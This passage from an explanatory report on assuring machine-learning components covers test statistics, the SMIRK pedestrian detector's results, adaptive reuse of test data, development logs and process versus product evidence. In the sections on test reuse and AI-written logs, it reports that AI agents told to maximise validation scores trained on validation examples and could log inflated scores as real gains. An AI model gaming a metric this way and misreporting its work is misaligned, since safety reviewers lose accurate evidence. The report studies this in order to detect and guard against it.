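The vehicle would have needed about 626 successes instead of 602 for the team to rule out a true rate below 60% with 95% confidence. If its true rate is 60.2%, the team would need about 160,000 missions to show that it is above 60%, so training a better agent would probably be easier.

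The random verification missions don't settle the question either, because the interval is even wider with 500 trials. The model-checking result is also uncertain, despite looking more exact, because the team estimated the probabilities in its simplified model from another 5,000 missions. Even if 60.4% were the success rate over those missions, the interval would run from about 59% to 62%.

The figures for unsafe zones have a different fault, which is that they are averages, while the requirement limits the time on each mission. If nine missions in ten spent 10 steps in unsafe zones and the tenth spent 69, the average would be 15.9, even though a tenth of all missions broke the limit. An average below 20 therefore does not show that the vehicle met the requirement, though an average above 20 would mean that at least one mission broke it.

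In the missions that began near the obstacle, the vehicle succeeded 144 times out of 250, or 57.6%. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would do this badly about 24% of the time, so the shortfall is weak evidence of a problem. The average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones is a definite failure. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle could not meet either requirement from these starting positions, and advised returning to stage three to reconsider the training and test plans.

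A reviewer would also want the raw counts. A collision rate of 7.56% over exactly 1,000 missions would mean 75.6 collisions, so either the rate or the number of missions is wrong.

### SMIRK's test results

The SMIRK group tested its pedestrian detector on 139,526 internal test images, and independent engineers then tested it on 208,884 verification images. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. The table gives results for the pedestrian detector alone and combined with SMIRK's out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, the second network that rejects images too different from the training data.

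| Requirement | Limit | Internal, detector alone | Internal, with OOD detector | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
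| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first three rows divide by all images in range, including those without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96% in the first row.)

The group had set the detection threshold on the validation data, but on the internal test data it gave more than four times the permitted number of false detections. Most were cones and spheres, which had not appeared in development. The OOD detector rejected all of these shapes. The 13 remaining false detections were all pedestrians around whom the pedestrian detector had drawn a poor box. G4.2 is therefore true only of the two networks together, not of the pedestrian detector alone, and the safety case must state which the claim covers.

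The OOD detector can also reject real pedestrians, and the internal tests understated how often. It added only 20 missed pedestrians within 80 metres on the internal test data, but 2,762 on the verification data, all within 50 metres of the car. The road worker accounted for 2,546 of these, perhaps because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training data. The pedestrians in the internal test data wore the same casual and business-casual styles as those in the development data, so they could not have exposed the problem. SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once it has rejected it, so a single mistake could make it ignore the road worker for the rest of the encounter.

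The last requirement set a limit of 1%, but the complete system reached 2.3% on the verification data. The group compared this figure with a limit of 3% and concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, although it failed this one as written. Writing J4.1 includes checking that the limits in the test report match those in the requirements, which would have revealed the difference.

The group also split its results by type of image, or slice. One slice contained pedestrians only partly in view at the edge of the picture. On the internal test data, the detector missed 169 of these 778 pedestrians, or 22%. These made up most of its 191 misses, although the slice contained only 0.6% of the images. Adding the OOD detector raised the miss rate to 24%. On the verification data, the rates were 16% without the OOD detector and 22% with it. None of SMIRK's requirements sets a numerical limit for such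 images, so the detector could meet them easily while missing about a fifth of the people just entering or leaving its view.

### How many candidates the team tested

The best internal test score, like the best validation score, is probably partly due to luck. Suppose the team with the delivery vehicle had trained ten agents, each with a true success rate of 58%, and run 1,000 separate missions with each. Each agent would have about an 11% chance of reaching the 60% target, but there would be about a two in three chance that at least one of the ten reached it.

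A standard bound allows for this. Take a model that the team has fixed before testing it on n independent cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). For k models, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most k times as large. Setting k·e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(k/δ) / (2n))

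With probability at least 1 − δ, none of the k models has a true error rate more than ε above its measured rate, so the bound holds for whichever model the team selects. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a version that bounds the difference between the true and measured rates in both directions, with 2k in place of k.

For 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, the margin ε is:

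| Candidates tested (k) | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, but it can change whether a model passes. Suppose the selected stop-sign detector misses 3.5% of signs in the test, against a limit of 5%. If it was the only candidate, its true miss rate is at most 4.7% with 95% confidence, and it passes. If it was the best of 100, the bound rises to 5.4%, and the test no longer shows that it meets the limit. The detector and its test results are the same in both cases, and only the model development log records how many candidates the team tried, so a reviewer needs the log to know which bound applies.

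The bound is also a reason to prefer the 2025 version of the method, which sends fewer candidates to internal testing and keeps k small.

Candidates from the same training procedure tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky pass than 100 unrelated models would, and the bound is too cautious. But the margin is too small when the test images are video frames, which are far from independent. SMIRK's pedestrian images for internal testing came from 1,232 scripted runs. With one candidate, the margin would be 0.3 points if each of the 139,526 images counted as a separate result, but 3.5 points if each run did. Even the larger margin assumes that the runs are a random sample of what the car will meet, whereas SMIRK's developers laid them out on a regular grid of speeds, angles and distances.

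### Testing, changing and testing again

The bound assumes that the team chose all its candidates before testing any of them. Development under AMLAS seldom works this way, because the team uses failures in one test, such as those in bright sunlight, to guide the design of the next candidate. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of the test data.

The margin can widen much more when developers use each test result to decide what to build next. Suppose they learn only whether each candidate passed. They can go in two directions after one test and four after two, so 100 rounds of testing allow about 2¹⁰⁰ possible models. The bound has to cover all of them, because nobody knows in advance which ones the team will build. For 10,000 cases, the margin rises from 1.9 points to 6.0. Developers usually see exact scores and individual mistakes, which reveal far more than a pass or a fail.

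An extreme case shows the danger. A thousand models guess at random on a test with 10,000 yes-or-no answers, and most score slightly above or below 50%. If someone reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote, the vote will score about 60% on this test but still be right only half the time on new cases.

According to *The Generic Holdout*, analysts can use a data set of n cases to reliably answer a number of questions exponential in n if they fix the questions in advance, but only a linear number if each question depends on earlier answers. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method that raises the linear limit to a quadratic one. The analyst queries the reserved data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. It returns the answer from the training data if that is close to the answer from the reserved data,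 and otherwise returns the reserved-data answer with noise added. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the proof, which holds however the analyst chooses the questions.

A safety team could use noisy answers while comparing candidates, but not as its final test results. Bertran and colleagues tested a simpler restriction, in which the developer learns only whether a new model beats the best so far. With 5,000 test cases, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the measured error of the seventh improved model is within 4.7 percentage points of its true error with 95% confidence. On eight data sets, AI agents given only this feedback built models at least as good as those of agents that saw full scores.

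In practice, reusing test sets has often done little harm. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that had been used for years to compare models. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test sets went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If developers had merely been fitting the old tests, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. The paper attributes the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images.

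*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, also from 2019, covers more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could check their progress repeatedly on one data set, and a second data set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing results on the two data sets gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These findings are more reassuring for a competition than for a safety case. A competition has to rank models correctly, but an ML safety requirement is a fixed target, and a model can keep its rank while its accuracy falls below that target. Accuracy dropped by more than ten points on the new ImageNet images, even though they came from a careful attempt to repeat the original process.

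Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how tuning on the test set affects reported accuracy and the ranking of models. They trained 36,000 models, choosing the best of 30 settings by either validation score or test score. Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy of every type of model, by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with only 2,767 examples. The best model stayed the same on all five data sets, and only two pairs of near-equal models changed places. In 35 of 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

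That last comparison offers a safety team limited reassurance, because variation between runs can raise or lower a score, whereas tuning on the test set raises it. An increase of 2.8 points would make a model with a true accuracy of 91% appear to exceed a 93% target. Fregonara and colleagues sampled their settings at random, and they warn that a search that learns from earlier results could inflate scores more.

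Other recent work points to rarer but larger failures. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that in about 10% of cases, tuning picked settings that did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports that the share of competitions in which AI research agents won medals was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when experimenters chose the final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. Part of that gain comes from picking entries that scored well on the test by luck, but it also suggests that the agents' validation scores often favoured the wrong entry.

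How developers use the data seems to matter more than how often they test. Bertran and colleagues found no sign of overfitting when agents ran ordinary searches. They then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points where the validation score improved, it was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

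Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect this. They summarised each model's recipe in at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had only the training data. The fresh agent failed to match the original score in all 38 overfitted cases, but in only 6 of the other 64. A safety team could run the same check by asking a second group to rebuild the selected model from the log without access to the internal test data. If the second model scored much worse, either the log was incomplete or the first score was inflated.

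Safety testing may be more exposed to adaptive reuse than competitions with a single score. A team testing a stop-sign detector measures missed signs, false reports and position errors, each in several kinds of weather. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that, over a certain range, the harm from adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria on which developers receive feedback. Detailed results that help the team improve its detector in fog therefore also use up the test data faster.

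The same can happen to verification data. If the selected model fails verification and the developers learn which scenes it failed on, those results will influence their next model, and the verification team will need new data to test it independently.

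## The development log and the reasons behind decisions

A reviewer needs the model development log to find out how many candidates a team tested. The log is also the only evidence for G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7, the claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process.

A log entry can contain what the developers did, the reason they gave at the time, and evidence that the reason was right. For example, the stop-sign team might write that it trained on images 1,280 pixels wide instead of 640 because distant signs would otherwise cover too few pixels. Its evidence might be that the wider images cut the share of signs missed beyond 60 metres from 9% to 4% on the validation data. Without that evidence, a reviewer would know what the team believed about distant signs but not whether the belief was true of this detector.

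### The sample entries in AMLAS

Hawkins and colleagues give three sample entries, on a decision threshold, early stopping and a regularisation penalty.

| Entry | Record | Reason | Evidence that would support the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Developers set the threshold at x | To keep false positives in the development data below y | The number of false positives at x |
| Early stopping | They stopped training once the loss had stayed within a small margin for 10 iterations | To avoid overfitting and cope with noise | Scores on noisy validation images for this model and for one trained longer |
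| Regularisation | They added a cost for the number of neurons | To get the simplest model that meets the safety requirements | The number of neurons with and without the penalty, and test results for both models |

All three entries record a choice and give a reason for it. Hawkins and colleagues also want the log to show how each choice affected the model, but none of the entries includes that evidence. The threshold entry comes closest, because anyone with the data can repeat the count. In the other two, the developers state only what they hoped to achieve.

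The early-stopping entry also treats two separate problems as one. Stopping early may keep a model from fitting the noise in its training examples, but a flat loss curve does not show whether the model can cope with a noisy camera image.

### What the SMIRK group recorded

Borg and colleagues published their log as about a page of prose, and explained their choice of network in the section before it. The main decisions were these:

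| Decision | Reason given | Link to a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, a small version of the YOLOv5 network | Best balance of speed and accuracy in the supplier's published tests, followed by a feasibility check | Indirect, through the requirement to process 10 images a second |
| Activation, optimisation and cost functions | They were the supplier's defaults | None |
| No pre-trained weights | None | None |
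| 10 passes through the data, in batches of 8 images | None | None |
| Frames from one video kept together | To avoid near-identical images in training and validation | Indirect, through more reliable validation scores |
| Threshold of 0.448 | To limit false detections to 0.1% of images | Direct |

Borg and colleagues cite a safety requirement only in the threshold entry. They could have cited one for the choice of YOLOv5s, but their figures weaken the reason they gave. At 10 images a second, the software has 100 milliseconds for each image. In the system tests, the median time was 22.0 milliseconds and the longest was 51.6. They also state that reacting faster than required would barely shorten the braking distance, and that networks with more layers are more accurate but slower. A network that took 1.9 times as long would still have met the limit on the slowest image, so they may have given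 up accuracy for speed they did not need. Training the next larger version and comparing the number of missed pedestrians would have shown whether they did.

The network was trained for ten passes over about 111,000 images in batches of eight, which gave nearly 14,000 updates per pass and about 139,000 in all. That may be plenty, but the group published no validation loss curve and no score for any other number of passes, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the network was still improving when training stopped.

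Even the threshold entry has flaws. Borg and colleagues write that their threshold of 0.448 met the limit on false detections "with a safety margin", but the rate they give is 0.1%, which is the limit itself. At that rate, there would be about 28 false detections among the 27,843 validation images. Only about 64 of those images would have shown a cylinder, so a reviewer could have predicted the later trouble with cones and spheres. The entry also omits the number of pedestrians missed at that threshold.

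### Better reasons outside the log

Some of the group's best-supported decisions appear elsewhere in the paper. One concerns the out-of-distribution detector, the network that rejects images unlike the training data. The group plotted its errors on validation images for objects at all distances, then for those more than 10, 20 and 30 metres away. At close range the detector could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians, which the group blamed on a shortage of close-up training images. Leaving out closer objects made the detector more accurate but meant using it less often, and the group set the minimum distance at 10 metres. The paper records this decision with its reason and evidence, but in the deployment stage's list of erroneous behaviour.

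The SMIRK group also changed how it chose which weights to keep. Training produces a new set of weights after each pass, and a fitness function scores each set so that developers can save the best. In the supplier's default function, 10% of the score is average precision with a predicted box counted as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%. The other 90% is the mean of average precision at ten overlap levels from 50% to 95%, which rewards tightly drawn boxes. The group used only the 50% measure.

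The change can alter which weights are selected. Suppose the weights after pass eight score 0.990 on the 50% measure and 0.80 on the ten-level average, while those after pass ten score 0.985 and 0.85. The default function gives 0.819 to pass eight and 0.864 to pass ten, so it selects pass ten. SMIRK's function selects pass eight. Borg and colleagues wanted a simpler measure that people could interpret. They could also have argued that finding a pedestrian matters more for braking than drawing a tight box. They call the choice of fitness function a delicate trade-off that a project team must agree on, but they don't record the choice in the log.

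The completed learning argument, in the paper's appendix, is even thinner. It keeps the claims about the type of model and its parameters but omits G4.7, the separate claim that the process was appropriate. The argument's closing list of items leaves out both the log and the internal test results, although the text above it cites both. AMLAS also asks developers to justify why the test results show that the model meets its requirements, but the group cites only the results themselves.

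G4.7 should also cover the software tools. The group explains its use of Python when discussing the study's limitations. Python gave easy access to machine-learning libraries, but it is not ideal for safety-critical software, and a real vehicle would need another language. The group is candid about this reason and does not claim that Python improves safety. If the explanation had been in the log, a reviewer could have seen there that the argument about tools does not carry over to a car.

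### Paperwork safety

In 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. With that assumption, the work became a "tickbox" exercise, as Haddon-Cave put it in the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

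In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He said its faults included documents assembled like archaeology, exercises done only for compliance, and audits that looked only at process.

An AMLAS team can develop the same attitude. Once a detector has passed its internal tests, everyone may assume that it works, and whoever completes the log has little reason to look for bad decisions. The SMIRK paper has a mild example from the data stage. The group required its data to include both positive and negative examples, and says it did so mainly to match earlier work and head off questions from safety assessors. It adds that object-detection data usually meets this requirement anyway, because the background of every picture is a negative example.

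Written reasoning can still be useful despite the failure of the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave called that safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident, which implies that a competent one would have found the danger. The case also covered a whole aircraft, and its main failure was to miss hazards, whereas AMLAS leaves hazard identification to the engineers responsible for the whole system.

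### Activities that could not have found the problem

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, offer a more precise way to criticise a log. They separate three purposes of safety work: making a system safer, learning how safe it is, and demonstrating its safety to others. People usually assume that an activity meant to demonstrate safety would have revealed any danger. They call an activity probatively blind when it would not have revealed danger and it increases people's confidence more than their knowledge.

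The records of four disasters and near-disasters contain examples. The maker of the Boeing 787's batteries scanned every battery for debris and wrinkles, but the scanners' resolution was too low to show either. After two batteries failed in 2013, investigators took others apart and found numerous defects. In an Australian home-insulation scheme in which four workers died, auditors checked paperwork for signs of fraud and inspected fewer than 1% of the installations.

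A development log that mentions no problems is ambiguous, because the developers may have looked and found nothing, or they may not have looked. The closest parallel comes from the space shuttle program. Before one flight, a report put the probability that foam would stay on a particular part of the fuel tank at 99%. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights where no foam was lost. After foam from that area struck Columbia's wing and destroyed the shuttle, investigators estimated the chance of losing foam there at 10%.

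A reviewer can test an entry by asking how likely the developers would have been to write it if the decision had been wrong. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that ten training passes were enough. The developers would offer a plausible reason 95% of the time if ten were enough, and 90% of the time if they were not, because they would not know the difference. After reading a plausible reason, the reviewer's estimate should be

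(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 81%

so the entry has added one percentage point. Now suppose it includes a validation curve that levels off before the tenth pass, which would happen 90% of the time if ten passes were enough but only 20% of the time if they were not. The estimate rises to about 95%. The probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two entries does not depend on their exact values.

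Rae and Alexander chose their cases from accidents in which mistaken beliefs had mattered, so they cannot say how common such blindness is. They also stress that it belongs to a particular activity carried out by particular people. It can therefore apply to a review of the log, but not to the log itself. A review is blind if the reviewer checks that every decision has a reason but never asks whether any of the reasons is false.

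### Reasons written afterwards

The SMIRK group gave no reason for training without pre-trained weights, but a reader can easily think of two. Training from scratch avoids inheriting faults from someone else's data, and simulated images differ from the photographs most networks train on. Both reasons are sensible, but we don't know whether either one motivated the group. A team completing its log at the end of a project could write down either in good faith, even if it played no part in the original decision.

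People also find reasons to dismiss bad results. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the crew tested a cement seal by lowering the pressure in a pipe. The pressure rose again, which should have counted as a failed test. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" from the surrounding pipe, ran a different test and accepted the seal. The well blew out, killing 11 people. Rae and Alexander warn that after an accident, hindsight and rationalisation can distort witnesses' accounts of what they believed, and that their earlier actions can be better evidence.

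Borg and colleagues report that they could apply AMLAS after an initial period of informal prototyping and still use what they had learnt from it. This helps companies that already have a prototype, but they may have made some decisions before applying the process meant to justify them. The published log is a continuous account without dates, so a reader cannot tell which reasons the group wrote down before it saw the results. The group says that outsiders can trace its safety evidence through individual changes in the public code repository, which would show when many of the actions were taken.

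It is harder to find out who made a decision. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the group removed most of the links between partners and their contributions. A reviewer with a question about the ten passes would not know whom to ask. Borg and colleagues accept that removing these links weakens the validity of their work.

Developers can guard against rationalisation by dating each entry and writing down what they expect before a training run. The SMIRK group could have written that it expected the validation loss to level off by the eighth pass, and that it would train longer if the loss was still falling at the tenth. A reviewer could then have learned something about the developers' judgement from either result. This adds a sentence or two to the log for each run, so a team could reserve it for decisions that affect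 a safety requirement.

### What a good log makes possible

Even a log that proves little can help developers find out why a model failed a test. When the group set SMIRK's threshold, it recorded the requirement it was trying to meet, the data it used and the value it chose, so anyone can trace the excess of false detections back to validation data with too few harmless objects. The cause would have been much harder to find if the group had recorded only the value, 0.448.

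Others can also use a log to repeat the work. The SMIRK group generated its data with scripts that anyone can run again, and it listed the network, the number of passes and the batch size. It did not list the random seed or the YOLOv5 release, so a reader would have to look for them in the repository. Without the release, "default settings" is a poor description because defaults can change between releases. Software that automatically saves the code version, settings, seed and scores of every run would record these details more reliably than a person could, but it would not record the reasons for each decision.

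When developers state the reasons for their decisions frankly, reviewers can find weak points more easily. Borg and colleagues disclose that they took their 93% accuracy target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked by experiment that it was suitable for SMIRK. A reviewer can see from this that the target did not come from an analysis of how often a car can be allowed to fail to brake.

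AMLAS contains no instruction for developers to record objections to their decisions. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for recording them. A defeater is a reason why a claim in a safety case might be false, or why its evidence might not support it. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation, drew up 16 criteria, and turned them into a card. Its headings cover what the objection challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has responded. The card also has space for assumptions, rebuttals and remaining risk. Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep rejected arguments, because the final safety case does not show what reviewers considered and dismissed.

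In one example, engineers claim that a drone reliably detects nearby aircraft because it combines several sensors. The objection is that badly calibrated sensors can make the same error, and combining them then amplifies it. The card records delayed evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights. The proposed fix stops the camera from pointing too near the sun, but the card notes that this fix is not available on every aircraft and leaves the objection open.

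A card for SMIRK might record the objection to G4.6 that ten passes were too few for rare views, such as pedestrians at the edge of the picture, about a fifth of whom the detector missed. The team could respond by training for 20 and 30 passes and counting the misses again. If the number hardly changed, the team could close the card and consider another explanation, such as the small number of such images in the training data. Either way, the log would contain the result of a test that could have counted against the developers' choice of ten passes.

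The evidence for the cards is slight. Gohar and colleagues present two case studies but no user study, so nobody yet knows whether reviewers find more faults with the cards than without them. Filling in a card also does not prevent mistakes. In the drone example, the claim under challenge has one number in the text and another on the card. Gohar and colleagues warn that a team could also fill its cards with minor objections and leave out the serious ones, which would make the exercise a matter of compliance again.

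### Legal duties and logs written by AI agents

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to keep part of this record. Under Annex IV, their technical documentation must include the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise, and decisions about trade-offs. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to many kinds of medical software, which could include a sepsis agent. It does not apply them directly to road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check which date applies to their product.

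Providers must have the documentation ready before they put a system on the market, but they need not record the reason for each decision when they make it. A company could therefore write its rationale in the last month of a project and still meet this duty. A well-written rationale is not enough for compliance, because the Act has separate requirements for accuracy and robustness. The threat of legal liability may also make developers less candid, as it did with SMIRK's partners. For example, a company may hesitate to write that it chose a network for convenience.

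AI agents can now write training code and run experiments themselves. When Bertran and colleagues told agents to maximise a validation score at all costs, some trained on the validation examples. An agent that did this while training a safety team's detector could log the inflated score as a real improvement.

An agent can also produce a fluent reason for any setting in seconds. When engineers wrote every entry by hand, a detailed log was at least evidence that somebody had spent time on the decisions, but it no longer is when an agent writes the entries. However, leaving out failed runs is harder to justify when an agent keeps the log, because recording them takes it little effort, and a complete list of them would be valuable to a reviewer.

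The team can separate the record of each training run from the agent's explanation of its decisions. Software that the agent cannot alter should save the settings and scores of every run, and the agent should write its reasons and predictions before each run starts. A reviewer can then compare the agent's account with the saved scores, pick a few decisions that affect safety requirements, and retrain the model with different choices.

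## From a sound process to a safe model

Suppose a reviewer checks the stop-sign team's log, retrains the detector with a few different settings and finds nothing wrong. The reviewer now has good reason to think that the team worked carefully. To treat this as evidence that the detector is safe, the reviewer has to assume that careful development produces safer models. Software engineers have argued about the equivalent assumption for ordinary software for more than twenty years, with little data to settle it.

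### Telling the two kinds of evidence apart

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, draws the usual distinction between evidence about the product, such as tests and formal proofs, and evidence about the process, such as the developers' qualifications and their use of coding standards.

Some items in a learning argument are harder to classify as product or process evidence. An item is product evidence if a reviewer could establish it with only the finished model and plenty of labelled images. If establishing it requires the log or a developer's memory, it is process evidence.

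An internal test score is product evidence, because the reviewer could run the same images through the model and get the same score. But its weight also depends on how many candidate models the team tried, which the reviewer cannot determine from the file.

Process evidence or product evidence can support a claim that a model has a property built into its architecture. For the monotone stopping-distance model, a log entry recording the reset of negative weights is process evidence, and it is wrong if the developers' code had a bug. The absence of negative weights in the model file is product evidence.

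A training curve is mostly evidence about the training process. A reviewer could recompute the finished model's validation loss, but the other points on the curve come from weights that no longer exist. Those points support the claim that the developers made a sensible decision about when to stop training.

In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly sort evidence by its role. Direct evidence shows that the software meets a safety goal. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is sound, for instance that engineers tested the version they delivered. Reinforcement evidence, such as the service history of existing systems, helps direct evidence support a more demanding goal.

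Verification results for the stop-sign detector are direct evidence of whether it finds signs, and a list of the recordings in each data set is backing evidence of whether it was tested properly. The reason for choosing a learning rate shows neither of these things, so it matters to safety only if good decisions tend to produce good models.

### The inference in four premises

Written out in full, the argument from the log to the model has four premises:

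1. The record of development is true and complete.
2. The decisions in the record were appropriate.
3. Appropriate decisions make it more likely that the model meets its safety requirements.
4. They still make this more likely once the reviewer has seen the test results.

Let S mean that the model meets its safety requirements, A that the decisions were appropriate, and T the test results. The last two premises are then

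P(S | A) > P(S | not A)

P(S | A, T) > P(S | not A, T)

The first inequality can be true when the second is false, because good tests might already reveal everything we could have predicted from the quality of the decisions.

A team can do a lot to ensure that its record is accurate, for example by saving every run automatically. It is harder to establish that the decisions were appropriate, because AMLAS doesn't define "appropriate" or include a check on the decisions. But a team can test a decision by training a model with a different choice, so it can also support this premise, though this requires more training runs.

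The third premise is a claim about development in general, so no single team can establish it from its own records. If "appropriate" means "able to produce a model that meets the requirements", the premise is also circular, because good decisions would lead to good models by definition. A reviewer would then have to see the model before judging the decisions. The premise is informative only if reviewers can judge the decisions by a standard fixed beforehand, such as accepted good practice.

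Picardi and colleagues relied on a very strong form of this premise when they had developers claim that training "ensures" robustness. Their description of the log implies a weaker one. A team might record that it dealt with overfitting by introducing dropout, a technique that switches off random units of the network during training. This entry shows that the team noticed a problem and applied an established remedy, but showing that the remedy worked requires comparing the model's scores with and without it.

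### The case for process standards

Aircraft software is the best test of the idea that a good process gives a safe product. DO-178B, a standard published in 1992, sorts software into five levels by the worst consequence of its failure, from Level A, where failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to Level E, where it would have no effect on the flight. By Rushby's count, developers must meet 66 objectives at Level A, 65 at Level B, 57 at Level C and 28 at Level D. The objectives include testing, reviewing requirements and tracing each requirement to the code, but none measures how often the software fails.

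*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports that more than 22,000 certified jet airliners were in service in 2014, and that no accident that destroyed an aircraft carrying passengers had been attributed to software failure. Rushby thinks DO-178B probably deserves some of the credit for this record, because it draws on long experience and inspectors check that companies follow it. He also lists other possible causes: investigators study every accident, new airliners resemble old ones, and a small number of experienced companies do most of the work.

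The record has since got worse. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met requirements that were themselves dangerous. Daniels had already noticed this pattern in less serious incidents, such as an Airbus overrunning the runway at Warsaw. DO-178B appears to be good at making software match its requirements, which is its actual aim.

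That success is hard to transfer to a stop-sign detector. The standard relies on tracing requirements to lines of code, which engineers cannot do with a trained network. Paterson and colleagues accept that established methods for assuring software do not apply to learnt components. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about newer systems, whose developers discover what a model can do after training it. The paper mainly concerns generative AI, but developers of a stop-sign detector also have to run it to find out which signs it misses.

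### Doubts about the link to failure rates

Standards like DO-178B assume that software developed to a higher assurance level is less likely to fail dangerously. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, questioned how much evidence there was for this and proposed relying more on evidence about the product. But he thought neither approach could readily show that developers had reduced the risks from software as far as was reasonably practicable, which is the usual legal test in Britain.

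The evidence is missing partly because it is hard to get. Weaver and colleagues point out that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the target rates are so low that years may pass without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a warning from DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012, that engineers cannot use software levels in a safety assessment as they would use hardware failure rates.

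Rushby describes the difficulty as a conundrum. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, yet the standard responds to a lower permitted failure rate by demanding more evidence of correctness. He sets out an answer that other researchers had proposed. Suppose that software is either perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously, or imperfect. Then

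P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure | imperfect)

If the software has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, and imperfect software fails once in 1,000 uses, the overall chance of failure is one in 100,000 per use. Further reviews and checks make imperfection less likely, so they reduce the expected failure rate even though nobody has measured it.

This reasoning barely helps with the stop-sign detector. The detector's requirements allow it to miss a sign in 5% of frames, so we already know it is imperfect. The first factor is therefore 1, and more careful development cannot reduce it. The reasoning works for a property that a model can have completely, such as never predicting a shorter stopping distance at a higher speed.

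In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway object to the argument from aviation's safety record. Developers' care might produce both conformance to a standard and safe operation, in which case the standard itself would add little. Several participants at a workshop Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

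This objection is less damaging for a reviewer than it looks. The third premise requires only that appropriate decisions correlate with safer models, and a common cause could produce that correlation. A thorough log might be useful evidence simply because careful people write thorough logs. But the link would weaken once regulators started to demand such logs, because careless teams would then write them too, and AI agents have made that easy.

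Some critics would move certification away from process altogether. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, compare software with a baby walker, which inspectors certify using precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. Habli and Kelly took a middle position in *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (2006). They agreed that sweeping claims about process were inadequate, but pointed out that a product argument also suffers if nobody knows where its evidence came from. They therefore wanted narrow process arguments, each attached to a specific item of product evidence and covering, for example, the reliability of a testing tool or the competence of its users. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, likewise calls it sensible to combine standards with an assurance case.

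By this standard, an entry listing the recordings in the internal test set is a good process argument, because it supports a particular test score. The claim that the development process as a whole was appropriate (G4.7) is closer to the sweeping kind of argument that Habli and Kelly wanted to replace.

### What the software data show

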